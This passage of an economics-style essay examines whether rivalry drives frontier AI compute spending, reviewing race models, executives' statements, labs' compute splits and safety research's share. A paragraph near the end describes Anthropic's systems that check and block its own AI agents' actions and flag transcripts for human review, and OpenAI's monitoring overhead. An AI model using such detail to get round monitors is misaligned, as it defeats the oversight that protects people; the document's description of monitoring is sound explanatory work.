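Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. With two teams and µ and e both at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability.

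Adding teams can also lower the risk instead of raising it. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. When µ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. When µ is 6, so that skill matters far more than corner-cutting, the same change lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

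Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, as in the contest model. Its safety, measured as the odds against causing a disaster, is

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

Performance grows with the compute spent on it, raised to the power β. A is a constant, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a better model safe. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If the developer doubles both kinds of compute, that chance rises to 26% when θ is 2 and falls to 17% when θ is 0.5.

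When developers are alike, cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous if θ is greater than α ÷ β, and safer if θ is smaller. Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete, which leaves it free to be careful. They checked these results by computer for a range of values but did not prove them in general.

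*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. When the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms put less of them into safety and more into speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than benefit it.

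Joining the race can be rational for a firm even if it makes disaster more likely. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner, and a disaster would cost every firm $300 billion, whoever caused it. A firm that stays out faces a 40% risk of disaster, an expected loss of $120 billion. If it joins, the risk rises to 45%, but it has an even chance of winning if there is no disaster. That reduces its expected loss to $107.5 billion, so it does better by joining. Dziuda said in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that the firms race "because other firms are racing."

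Giving each firm more resources makes AGI arrive sooner but also makes it safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number. If there are more firms than that, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

### When danger stops a race

In the models so far, developers choose once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. The firms always race if the risk is low, and hold back to let safety catch up if it is high. In between, either racing or holding back can sustain itself.

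For example, suppose both firms' profits grow 10% a year if they race and 6% if they move only as fast as safety work allows. Once racing carries a disaster risk of more than 4% a year, both would do better by slowing down together. But the risk depends only on the leading model, so a firm that is level with its rival can't reduce it by stopping alone. The firms can therefore remain stuck in a race that neither wants. Secrecy makes the race harder to avoid, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

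In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh studied firms that cannot restart once they stop. In a simple version, two firms divide a fixed market in proportion to how many years each has spent advancing. After t years, a firm that continues alone increases its profits at a rate of 1 ÷ (2t) a year. If the risk of disaster is 5% a year, continuing stops being worthwhile after ten years, so both firms stop. A firm with no rival would stop at once, since it already has the whole market. The ten-year limit depends on each firm seeing when the other stops. If they learn this slowly enough, they may race until disaster strikes.

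*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that if coming first brings a large enough advantage, players race no matter how bad the shared catastrophe would be. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can also make firms too slow, because each waits to learn from the others' experiments. AI developers have some reason to wait, since copying a leader costs much less than exploring on their own.

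Most of these models explain little about the size of budgets. Armstrong and colleagues hold each team's capability fixed, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the firms' resources fixed, and Fudenberg and Koh assume development is free. Rivalry in these models changes how fast developers move and how careful they are. Jensen and colleagues let developers choose how much compute to buy, but they focus on how that choice affects safety.

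### An attempt to measure the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long three competing labs would take to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 18 months if they put half their compute into capability research, and 69 months if they had to follow the common limit that was best for them jointly.

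Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. Labs acting together would accept the delay if it cut cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting their reward a month later. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the danger it creates, so it would need a cut three times as large, or 0.75 points. Competition adds another 7.5 points, because delay also lets rivals get ahead. This brings the required cut to about 8.3 points, and with five labs it rises to 16.3.

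Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the labs in the model spend half their compute on capability research, so the 7.5 points attributed to it are whatever the other factors fail to explain. That remainder makes the contest appear to matter ten times as much as everything else. The modeled labs also ignore revenue from customers when making decisions, so if demand is a real reason for rapid research, the model attributes its effect to rivalry.

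Gan also calculates how much of the extra catastrophe risk from racing would disappear without the contest. The answer depends on whether labs already take full account of the danger they create, and on how dangerous development is:

| Assumed risk at full speed | Remove the contest first | Remove it after labs count the full danger | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

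These are shares of extra risk, so they don't measure how much of the spending comes from rivalry. Total compute in the model grows at a fixed rate whatever the labs do. The results do show that, even in a model built around racing, how much the contest matters depends heavily on which other causes are present.

Experiments can test how people behave without assuming they calculate like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) linked unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance. Every version of the game included a rival, so the experiment can't show how players would have behaved without one.

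### What executives have said, and to whom

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended a sharp rise in capital expenditure on an earnings call in July 2024, telling investors that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Part of his reasoning was that Google could use spare infrastructure elsewhere in its business. This is the logic of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller should stock more papers if unsold copies keep some value, and it would apply even without rivals.

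Mark Zuckerberg's argument for the spending has more to do with rivalry. On a podcast in September 2025, Meta's chief executive said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk, because it would leave a company poorly placed for the most important technology in history. Meta was trying to hire leading researchers at the time, and promising them almost unlimited compute helped.

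Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said in interviews that he would have kept AI in the lab for longer if it had been up to him, and that ChatGPT's success set off an intense commercial race. This account is flattering to Hassabis, whose company was slow to release a chatbot. But at Davos in January 2026, according to Fudenberg and Koh, he also said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined in. Amodei agreed, but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

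Those answers come close to admitting that their companies are racing. They were also cheap to give, because nobody was offering such a deal.

In its prospectus, Anthropic told potential investors that "the market for compute is intensely competitive", as Forlini reported, and that cloud companies that also compete with it could "prioritize their own compute needs". It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how much each risk influences spending.

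The emails made public around the lawsuit *Musk v. OpenAI* are more useful, because they weren't meant for investors or the public. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that somebody would probably build advanced AI anyway, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Musk that he and Greg Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

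In December 2018, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they had no chance of staying relevant compared with Google without far more money. He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

Private emails can also be written to persuade. Altman was seeking support from Musk, a rich man who feared Google, and Musk had wanted OpenAI to become part of Tesla. Each side in the lawsuit also had reason to publicise the emails that helped its case. Still, OpenAI had no product to sell in 2018, so customer demand can't explain why its founders and backers thought it needed billions. Fear of Google was one of their main reasons for wanting to build AI at all.

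### How rivalry turns into orders for chips

One way rivalry can drive spending is by shortening the time a lead lasts. Suppose a new model costs $6 billion to develop. A developer with no rival might replace it every two years, at a cost of $3 billion a year. If a competitor releases a better model every six months, keeping up costs $12 billion a year. Some of the extra $9 billion benefits customers, who get better models sooner, but the developer would not have chosen to spend it without a rival.

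Developers that publish their models for anyone to use can shorten a lead further. This pushes spending up, because the leader has to release its next model sooner, but also down, because each model earns less. If the best model brings in an extra $1 billion of profit a month, a 12-month lead is worth $12 billion, which more than covers the $6 billion cost of building the model. If a free model catches up after four months, the lead is worth only $4 billion and the developer would lose money by building the model.

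Gan models the extreme case, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real developers publish late and keep some findings secret. Their spending has kept rising, which suggests that a lead of a few months is still worth a great deal to them.

Developers also compete for researchers. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that the researchers Meta was recruiting wanted few people to manage and as many chips as possible. Compute helps a developer recruit only if it offers more per researcher than other employers do. If every developer doubled its compute per researcher, none would become more attractive to recruits, although all the researchers could run more experiments.

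Developers also compete to raise money. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in June 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the listing as part of a battle for computing power, in which the first company to go public would have an immediate advantage in buying chips and data centres and in hiring. Investors are part of the commercial explanation, but developers may raise money earlier and in larger amounts because their rivals are about to do the same.

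### The United States and China

Governments are also competing in AI. Ferguson (2026) describes two races in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, one between a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, and argues that only money and physical limits hold either of them back. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that President Trump had already cancelled his predecessor's safety-reporting rules, and that the plan called for removing barriers to innovation.

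*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that a country that raced would avoid any rule that might slow its own developers and would try to slow everyone else's. One assumption behind this policy is that another country is racing or soon will be. A country that acts on this assumption gives its rival evidence that it is racing, which can lead the rival to race too and make the assumption true.

National rivalry explains the lack of restrictions better than it explains the size of budgets. The money comes mostly from companies, and the research budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai are tiny compared with OpenAI's. China's largest technology companies spend much more than those two, but outsiders don't know how much of that goes to frontier models. An American developer could probably have bought fewer chips in 2025 and still stayed ahead of its Chinese rivals, but it had more reason to worry about its American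 ones.

Arbel and Tokson argue that the contest with China isn't really a race and isn't worth pursuing. Even if they are right, a government that believes in the race may approve power plants and data centres faster. Faster approvals make spending easier but don't explain why companies want to spend.

### Is there a prize to win?

Rivalry can drive spending only if one developer's success takes something valuable from the others. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* reports that SpaceX told investors its potential market was worth $28.5 trillion, with about 80% of it in business applications. That share is almost $23 trillion, but the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion on software and IT. The essay infers that the rest must come from replacing office workers, and argues that the first company to reach AGI would not collect the windfall it expects.

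The prize could drive spending even if firms are wrong about its value. If two firms wrongly believe that it is worth $1,000 billion, they will each spend $250 billion. The mistake limits how long they can keep spending, because investors will eventually notice that nobody is winning the money.

Another objection is that several developers are doing well at once, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues both growing fast. This counts against the idea that only one company can win, but companies competing for market share would still race each other. The stronger version of the objection is that the market itself is growing. If a better model brings in $100 of new business and $70 of it comes from people who were not using AI before, only $30 comes at a rival's expense. Nobody has published such a breakdown, so it is hard to say how much of the spending comes from rivalry.

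The contest model also predicts that companies that spend more will earn more, and the results of the two leading companies don't fit this well. Anthropic accounted for about 31% of their combined compute spending in 2025, but 63% of their combined revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Accounting differences exaggerate its revenue share, and revenue may lag spending. Even so, better methods and a better choice of customers seem to have made up for a great deal of compute. Defenders of the model can reply that Anthropic later ran short of capacity and had to order much more.

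Some companies sell compute to their rivals, as SpaceX and Google do to Anthropic. A company that expected the winner to take everything would be foolish to do this unless it thought its own chances were poor. SpaceX may think its chances are poor. Google is better placed, and because it owns a share of Anthropic, it makes money whichever of them succeeds. These deals suggest that neither company expects the winner to take everything.

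Finally, people can benefit from talking about a race, because it helps them persuade investors that waiting is dangerous and governments that rules would help the other side. But the pressure on developers is real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less careful competitors.

Some executives have also asked for rules that would bind their own companies. Bueno de Mesquita argues that a racing firm should want such rules, because a limit on everyone relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety. But an established company might instead want them to keep out newcomers, so a request for regulation doesn't show whether a developer feels trapped in a race. Its use of compute is better evidence, because a developer that fears being overtaken should keep many of its chips on the next model even when paying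 customers are waiting.

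## How developers divide their compute between research and customers

Frontier developers seem to use most of their compute for work other than serving paying customers. Companies would do this if they feared being overtaken or if they only wanted to make discoveries, but not if they were buying chips to fill current orders. This split can therefore show whether current sales drive the spending, but it is weak evidence of whether research or competition does.

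No frontier developer publishes a full breakdown. The estimates in this table come from prospectuses, press reports and investor documents, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Developer | Period | Compute spending | Share | What the share covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | Research compute |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $16 billion | about 56% | Research compute |
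| Anthropic (press reports) | 2025 | $6.8 billion | 60% | Research compute |
| Anthropic (prospectus) | 2025 | $7.3 billion | at least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic (prospectus) | First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | at least 73% | Everything except paying customers |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $180 million | 79% | Research compute |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $192 million | 95% | Research compute |

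OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and $1.8 billion on inference. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI had spread some of its research costs over two years, which gives a research share of 74%. Assuming three years instead raises the share only to 77%.

A bigger problem is that the figures leave out the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. OpenAI did not pay for that compute before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If Microsoft spent as much on it in 2024 as OpenAI spent on inference, research accounted for only 58% of the combined total. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft may have spent less, so research's share was probably between 58% and 74%.

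The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to research fell in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $9 billion on research compute, or 56% of the $16 billion it reportedly spent in total, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* puts the share at about half. Spending on all other compute grew from $1.8 billion to about $7 billion, so more than half of that year's increase went to uses other than research. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the share probably did fall.

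MiniMax and Z.ai have the best-documented figures, because both published prospectuses before selling shares in January 2026. Research makes up a high share of their compute spending, partly because they sell so little. Epoch AI found that in the first half of 2025, Z.ai had $27 million of revenue and spent $9 million on inference and $183 million on research compute. A company with no customers would have a research share of 100%, however little research it did, so a high share is more informative at a company with many customers, such as Anthropic.

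### How an income statement limits the customers' share

Anthropic does not publish how much compute it uses to serve customers. Its prospectus describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it plans and assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* quotes it. The accounts still put a ceiling on the customers' share:

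1. An income statement groups costs by purpose. One line, cost of revenue, covers what it cost to deliver the products that customers paid for. Research has a line of its own.
2. Compute for paying customers belongs in cost of revenue, usually alongside other items such as support staff and payment fees. It can't cost more than the whole line.
3. Anthropic separately reports its total spending on compute and infrastructure, whatever the purpose.
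4. Dividing cost of revenue by total compute spending gives the largest share that paying customers could have used.

Anthropic's cost of revenue in the first half of 2026 was $2.4 billion, according to Kahn, and its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes. Paying customers therefore accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* gives the same figure, and 38% for 2025. The true shares are probably lower, because cost of revenue can also include support staff and fees. If those came to $400 million in the first half of 2026, for example, the customers' share was 22%.

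The other 73% covers research, free users, Anthropic's own use of Claude, and possibly rented chips that stood idle. Serving free users is closer to advertising than to research, since the company hopes some of them will start paying. Some internal use supports research, but some doesn't, such as when a salesperson asks Claude to draft a contract.

Older press reports allow a rough estimate of these other uses. They put Anthropic's 2025 training spending at $4.1 billion and its gross margin at 40%. Epoch AI inferred that serving customers cost the other 60% of its $4.5 billion in revenue, or $2.7 billion. The ceiling from the prospectus is almost the same, at 38% of $7.3 billion, or $2.8 billion. Both figures probably come from the same company accounts, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Adding the $2.8 billion to training spending gives $6.9 billion, which leaves about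 $0.4 billion, or 6% of the total, for free users and internal use. But that remainder could be just the difference between a December projection and the final accounts.

Even a small remainder can matter for policy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a regulator deciding where a developer should get the compute for more safety research. Under the paper's main assumptions, taking it from capability research is always cheaper if that research uses more than 64% of the developer's compute. Below that, taking it from customers can be cheaper. If free users and internal use took ten percentage points of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, its research share could have been as low as 63%, and the cheaper source could change.

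Paying customers account for only about a fifth of the recent increase in Anthropic's compute spending, if cost of revenue is a fair guide to the compute they use. Total compute spending rose from about $3.7 billion in an average half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue grew to about seven times its earlier level over the same period, but the cost of serving customers rose only about 70%, from $1.4 billion to $2.4 billion. A company that ordered chips mainly to fill current orders would have given customers most of the new capacity, especially when so many of them were running into usage limits.

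### What Anthropic gave up by rationing its customers

Those limits were a real nuisance. UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, an investor newsletter, counts five major outages in March 2026, and relays complaints from users of Anthropic's coding tool who had exhausted a five-hour allowance in under 90 minutes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* infers from Anthropic's unmet demand how highly the company values research. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

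1. Customers wanted to buy more than Anthropic could supply. Its prospectus says that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity.
2. Anthropic could have moved chips from research to those customers, since it runs all its compute as one pool.
3. It kept the chips in research. The prospectus describes the company as "first and foremost a research lab".
4. It made this choice deliberately and in its own interest.

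If all four are true, a unit of compute was worth more to Anthropic in research than the revenue it would have earned from customers.

The earlier calculation suggests that this revenue was at least $6.70 for each dollar spent serving customers in the first half of 2026 ($16.3 billion ÷ $2.4 billion). On the simplest reading, Anthropic therefore valued a dollar of research compute at more than $6.70.

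A value of $6.70 per dollar seems far too high for the whole research budget. At that rate, the $6.5 billion of compute that paying customers did not use would have been worth about $44 billion, 2.7 times Anthropic's revenue for the period. Anthropic could not have sold it for that much, because customers would have had to buy nearly four times as much as they did at the same prices.

But $6.70 is an average and, as in the newsvendor problem, what matters is the revenue from one more dollar of compute. Anthropic could have sold more compute at full price to customers who pay for what they use, but only until it had served everyone in the queue. To sell more after that, it would have had to cut prices for everybody.

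How much that would hurt depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites estimates just above one for language models in the short run. The revenue from an extra unit is

marginal revenue = price × (1 − 1 ÷ elasticity)

With an elasticity of 1.1, marginal revenue is 9% of the price, so the $6.70 falls to about 60 cents, less than the dollar the compute cost. With an elasticity of 2, it falls to $3.35. The argument therefore implies a high value for research compute only while paying customers are in the queue, and Anthropic has not published how long the queue was.

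The second premise is weaker because Anthropic orders most of its compute long in advance. Its plans for early 2026 could be based only on the results of 2025, when each dollar spent on serving customers brought in only about $1.65. Its allocation that spring may therefore reflect what it had planned months earlier more than what it preferred once the customers had arrived.

Anthropic's compute is also harder to move between uses than the company's phrase suggests. The company warns in the prospectus that if its needs change, it could be left with infrastructure that suits them poorly. Epoch AI notes that a developer may not control the chips that serve its models through a cloud partner such as Amazon, and so may be unable to move them to research. Part of the split between customers and research therefore depends on contracts and hardware, and Anthropic can't adjust that part from week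 to week.

Anthropic could also have raised its prices. Suppose customers want 10% more than it can supply. With a price elasticity of 1.1, raising prices by about 9% would end the queue, and Anthropic would earn 9% more from the same chips without taking any from research. Sacra reported that it cut prices instead, so it was giving up revenue even on the chips it did allocate to customers. The queue may show only that Anthropic was willing to charge less to gain market share.

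The price Anthropic paid for more compute is a better measure of what compute was worth to it. If its short-term compute in the third quarter cost twice the long-term rate, as assumed earlier, then compute that normally costs a dollar must have been worth at least two dollars in research. Otherwise Anthropic could have moved research chips to customers and rented less. Two dollars is probably closer to the truth than $6.70, unless Anthropic wanted more short-term compute than anyone could sell it.

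Even the full $6.70 would not show that Anthropic cares about anything besides sales, because research can bring in revenue later. To be worth $44 billion, the $6.5 billion of compute would eventually have to earn that much, which is a little over half of one year's sales at the October 2026 rate of $80 billion a year. Better models could plausibly bring in that much, because customers switch developers so readily.

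OpenAI, by contrast, has at least once moved compute from research to customers. UncoverAlpha quotes Altman as saying that a surge in demand forced the company to do "a lot of unnatural things", which included borrowing compute from its research division and slowing down new features. For a while, serving those customers was worth more to OpenAI than the experiments it put off. Altman evidently saw this as an emergency measure, but it shows that a research lab will give up some research compute when demand is strong enough. UncoverAlpha thinks Anthropic was reluctant to do the same because a developer that takes compute away from training can fall behind on the next model.

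### What a high research share can and can't settle

These accounts are strong evidence that current sales are not the only driver of compute spending. Paying customers used so little of Anthropic's compute that free users and internal use are unlikely to explain the rest. OpenAI's 2024 figures also support this, since it spent nearly three times as much on research as on inference that year. The split was more even in 2025, and if that trend has continued, serving users may now take most of OpenAI's compute.

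The accounts provide no evidence against *future* sales as a reason for spending on compute, and they can't separate research from rivalry as motives. Suppose a developer spends $50 million testing a new training method. Its researchers may want to find out whether the method works, or its executives may have heard that a competitor will release a better model in the spring. The compute used and the expense recorded are the same in both cases. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic needs faster research to avoid losing to its rivals, so even its executives might struggle to separate the two motives.

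### Inside the research budget

Breaking research compute down further may resolve this difficulty. A developer mainly hurrying to release models might put much of its research compute into final training runs, while one mainly exploring would put little there. The evidence so far suggests that developers are mainly exploring. In the estimates from Denain and Wu given earlier, final runs made up from 9.6% of research compute at OpenAI to 22.6% at MiniMax.

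Epoch AI estimated the cost of each released model's training run and compared the total with the developer's spending on research compute over a period shifted one quarter earlier, because developers pay for a model's development some months before releasing it. Most of the uncertainty comes from a few large models. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the highest estimate is less than a quarter of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute.

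The share of MiniMax's research compute that went to final runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu think cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding all video models, final runs came to about 12% of research compute, and adding Hailuo 02 alone could raise that to between roughly 16% and 48%. The budget is also uncertain, because Denain and Wu put MiniMax's research compute at $141 million over twelve months, while Epoch AI's other analysis estimates $142 million for the last nine of those months alone. Both can be right only if they count different things. If the second is correct, the twelve-month total was probably higher and the share of final runs lower.

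The most detailed public record comes from a much smaller project. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, analysed the logs of Moshi, a model with 7 billion parameters that holds spoken conversations. The research lab Kyutai developed it over nine months and gave them records of 3,534 separate training runs. These cover every part of Moshi except the text model it builds on:

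| Use of chip time | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Designing the model and tuning its settings | 71% |
| Debugging and failed runs | almost 14% |
| Safety analyses and tests of individual design choices | 11% |
| Final training | under 4% |

The final training run took a smaller share of compute when the work was newer. Kyutai's text model was fairly standard, and its final run used about 15% of its total development compute. The main speech model was one of the first of its kind, and its final run used about 2.5%.

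López-Rauhut and colleagues caution that their numbers apply only to Moshi, and a frontier developer's pattern could be quite different. But the comparison within the project makes sense, because people building something new have to try more things that don't work. OpenAI's 9.6% falls between Kyutai's two figures, which fits a developer that combines familiar methods with new ones.

This is good evidence that most research compute goes to exploration, but it doesn't show why a developer explores. A company racing to find a new method before its competitors would also run thousands of experiments, abandon most of them and spend little on the final run. It might even waste more on failed runs, because people make more mistakes when they hurry.

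### Records that could tell discovery from racing

Better records would at least clarify what Anthropic's 73% includes. Chan and colleagues consider the distribution of compute one of the easier things for companies to track. They suggest that governments collect this data confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry, and that independent researchers estimate it from public sources, as Epoch AI does. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* also proposes that developers measure idle capacity. With separate figures for free users, internal use, idle chips and experiments, outsiders would no longer need to infer the research share from what is left over.

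Separating the compute used to pursue discoveries from the compute used to keep up with rivals would require dated records of what each large block was for. If a rival releases a strong model in March and a developer has moved a fifth of its research chips from long-term projects to a quick response by April, that move is fairly clearly due to competition. If the developer's allocation hardly changes when rivals release models but shifts whenever one of its own experiments succeeds, it is probably determined by research needs.

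It would also help to know how much extra a developer pays for speed. A team can often run the same experiments over a year on cheap long-term capacity or within a few months on expensive short-term capacity. The difference in cost measures the developer's impatience, which may come from rivalry or from another motive, such as wanting to cure a disease sooner. Internal requests for compute, particularly those that managers turned down, could show which motive it was. A team that needs 10,000 chips before June might write that it wants "to finish before Google" or "to test whether this works at scale". Employees may word their requests more carefully if they know that auditors will read them, so the dates and prices would be more reliable than the stated reasons.

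Answering this question would require records for individual companies, because industry totals can hide how one company responds to another. If one developer moves chips towards a quick release while another moves the same number away, the total stays the same. Company records are commercially sensitive, and Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive measurements only with independent auditors or a few government officials.

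Labelling research compute by purpose may take only a modest amount of work. In the Moshi project, 13% of the runs used nearly 89% of the compute, so a developer could leave out most of its experiments and still account for most of its compute. Anthropic tried labelling its research compute this way, on a best-effort basis, for one week in 2026. It would need labels for some months before and after a rival's release to show how it responds.

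## How much goes to safety research, against what was promised

Anthropic labelled its research compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, and estimated that safety work used about 6% of it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September, and is the most direct public measure of safety's share of research compute at a frontier developer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published an equivalent, so outsiders have to judge them by their papers, staff and promises.

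### What the 6% measures

The 6% is a share of research compute, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute is lower. If research took 70% of the total that summer, safety took about 4%. Anthropic spent about $760 million a week on all compute in the third quarter, so safety research would have cost about $32 million a week. At that rate, it would cost $1.7 billion a year, nearly four times what the company spent on all compute in 2023.

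The labels were only a best effort, and errors in labelling capability research affect safety's share much more than errors in labelling safety research, because the capability category is so large. If 3% of the compute labelled as capability research really went to safety, safety's true share would be 8.8% instead of about 6%. If 3% of the compute labelled as safety really went to capability research, the true share would be 5.8%.

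The week may also have been unusual. If a big training run took up 30% of Anthropic's research compute that week, safety work would have made up 8.6% of the rest. Heavy safety testing before a release would instead raise safety's share for the week.

Anthropic also estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute in the same week. Adding this to the 6% could count some compute twice, since an AI agent can do safety research.

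Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute does not measure the company's total safety effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The warning is reasonable, because a team studying how a model reaches its answers may need years of skilled work but relatively few chips. It is also convenient for a company with a low share, and it is in some tension with Anthropic's older argument that safety researchers need frontier models, which are expensive to run.

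Nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of the 6%. In September, the company said it planned to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessors, and that the evaluators would monitor measures such as this one. It also said it would expect the numbers to change if developers coordinated on slowing down.

### What counts as safety research

The share depends heavily on what the company counts as safety research. The table's example is Alder, the hypothetical lab that spends $7 billion a year on research compute and $3 billion on serving customers. The table starts with a narrow definition of safety and adds one kind of work at a time.

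| Work counted as safety | Compute added | Running total | Share of research compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studying how to understand and control models | $280 million | $280 million | 4% |
| Testing models for dangerous behaviour before release | $140 million | $420 million | 6% |
| Securing models and monitoring the lab's own AI agents | $140 million | $560 million | 8% |
| Training models to follow instructions | $700 million | $1,260 million | 18% |
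| Filtering customers' requests for misuse | $300 million | $1,560 million | 21% |

The filters run while Alder serves its customers, so the last row adds $300 million to research compute as well as to safety. Alder could also divide the narrowest safety total by all its compute and get 2.8%. It could therefore report anything from about 3% to 21% without changing how it uses its compute.

Instruction training makes the biggest difference in this example. It makes a model both safer and easier to sell, though a more obedient model can also be more useful to a criminal. Some established safety methods, including Constitutional AI, are forms of instruction training, but Alder would do most of this training even if it cared only about sales.

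The other rows have similar problems. Testing finds dangers but doesn't remove them, and some tests also help Alder sell the model. Security keeps a model away from thieves who might strip out its safeguards, but it also protects the lab's most valuable property. Misuse filters protect people today, but researchers may learn little from them about making the next model safe.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents shows how large this kind of work can get. One system checks agents' actions before they are carried out and can block them. IT之家 reported that it handled more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read the 50 or so most urgent. This monitoring reduces risk, but very little of it is research.

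OpenAI's closest figure to Anthropic's 6% also concerns monitoring. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's estimate for its new monitoring. If that 20% applied to everything OpenAI runs, monitoring would use 20 units of compute for every 100 units of other work, or 17% of the total. If it applied to only half of that work, monitoring would use 9%. Counting monitoring as safety spending would make OpenAI look much more committed to safety than Anthropic, but monitoring would add nothing to OpenAI's share if only research counted.

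Several people who want to limit capability research have tried to define it in a way that companies can't exploit. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Alder's instruction training would therefore count. Dean and Larsen admit that the definition is hard to make precise.

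Their example of a company's report, which uses illustrative figures rather than measurements, puts 64% of all compute in capability research, 4% in other research and 4% in misuse filters. Other research is then 5.9% of research compute, almost the same as Anthropic's estimate. Counting the misuse filters as safety research too would raise safety's share to 11%.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also rather overcount capability work than undercount it. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work, but they prefer a narrower one, partly because companies could then use the rest of their compute to improve safety. They also think work that needs little compute is not worth arguing about.

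A rule meant to slow AI progress has reason to exclude safety work that also makes models more useful, since a company could otherwise relabel its experiments as safety research and continue them. But excluding that work makes the definition less suitable for measuring effort. A company describing its own record has an incentive to include it. Anyone comparing the shares of compute that two companies give to safety research needs to know how each company defined it.

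### Counting papers and people

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures published research instead of compute. It covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. It used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. It then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a trend for each company.

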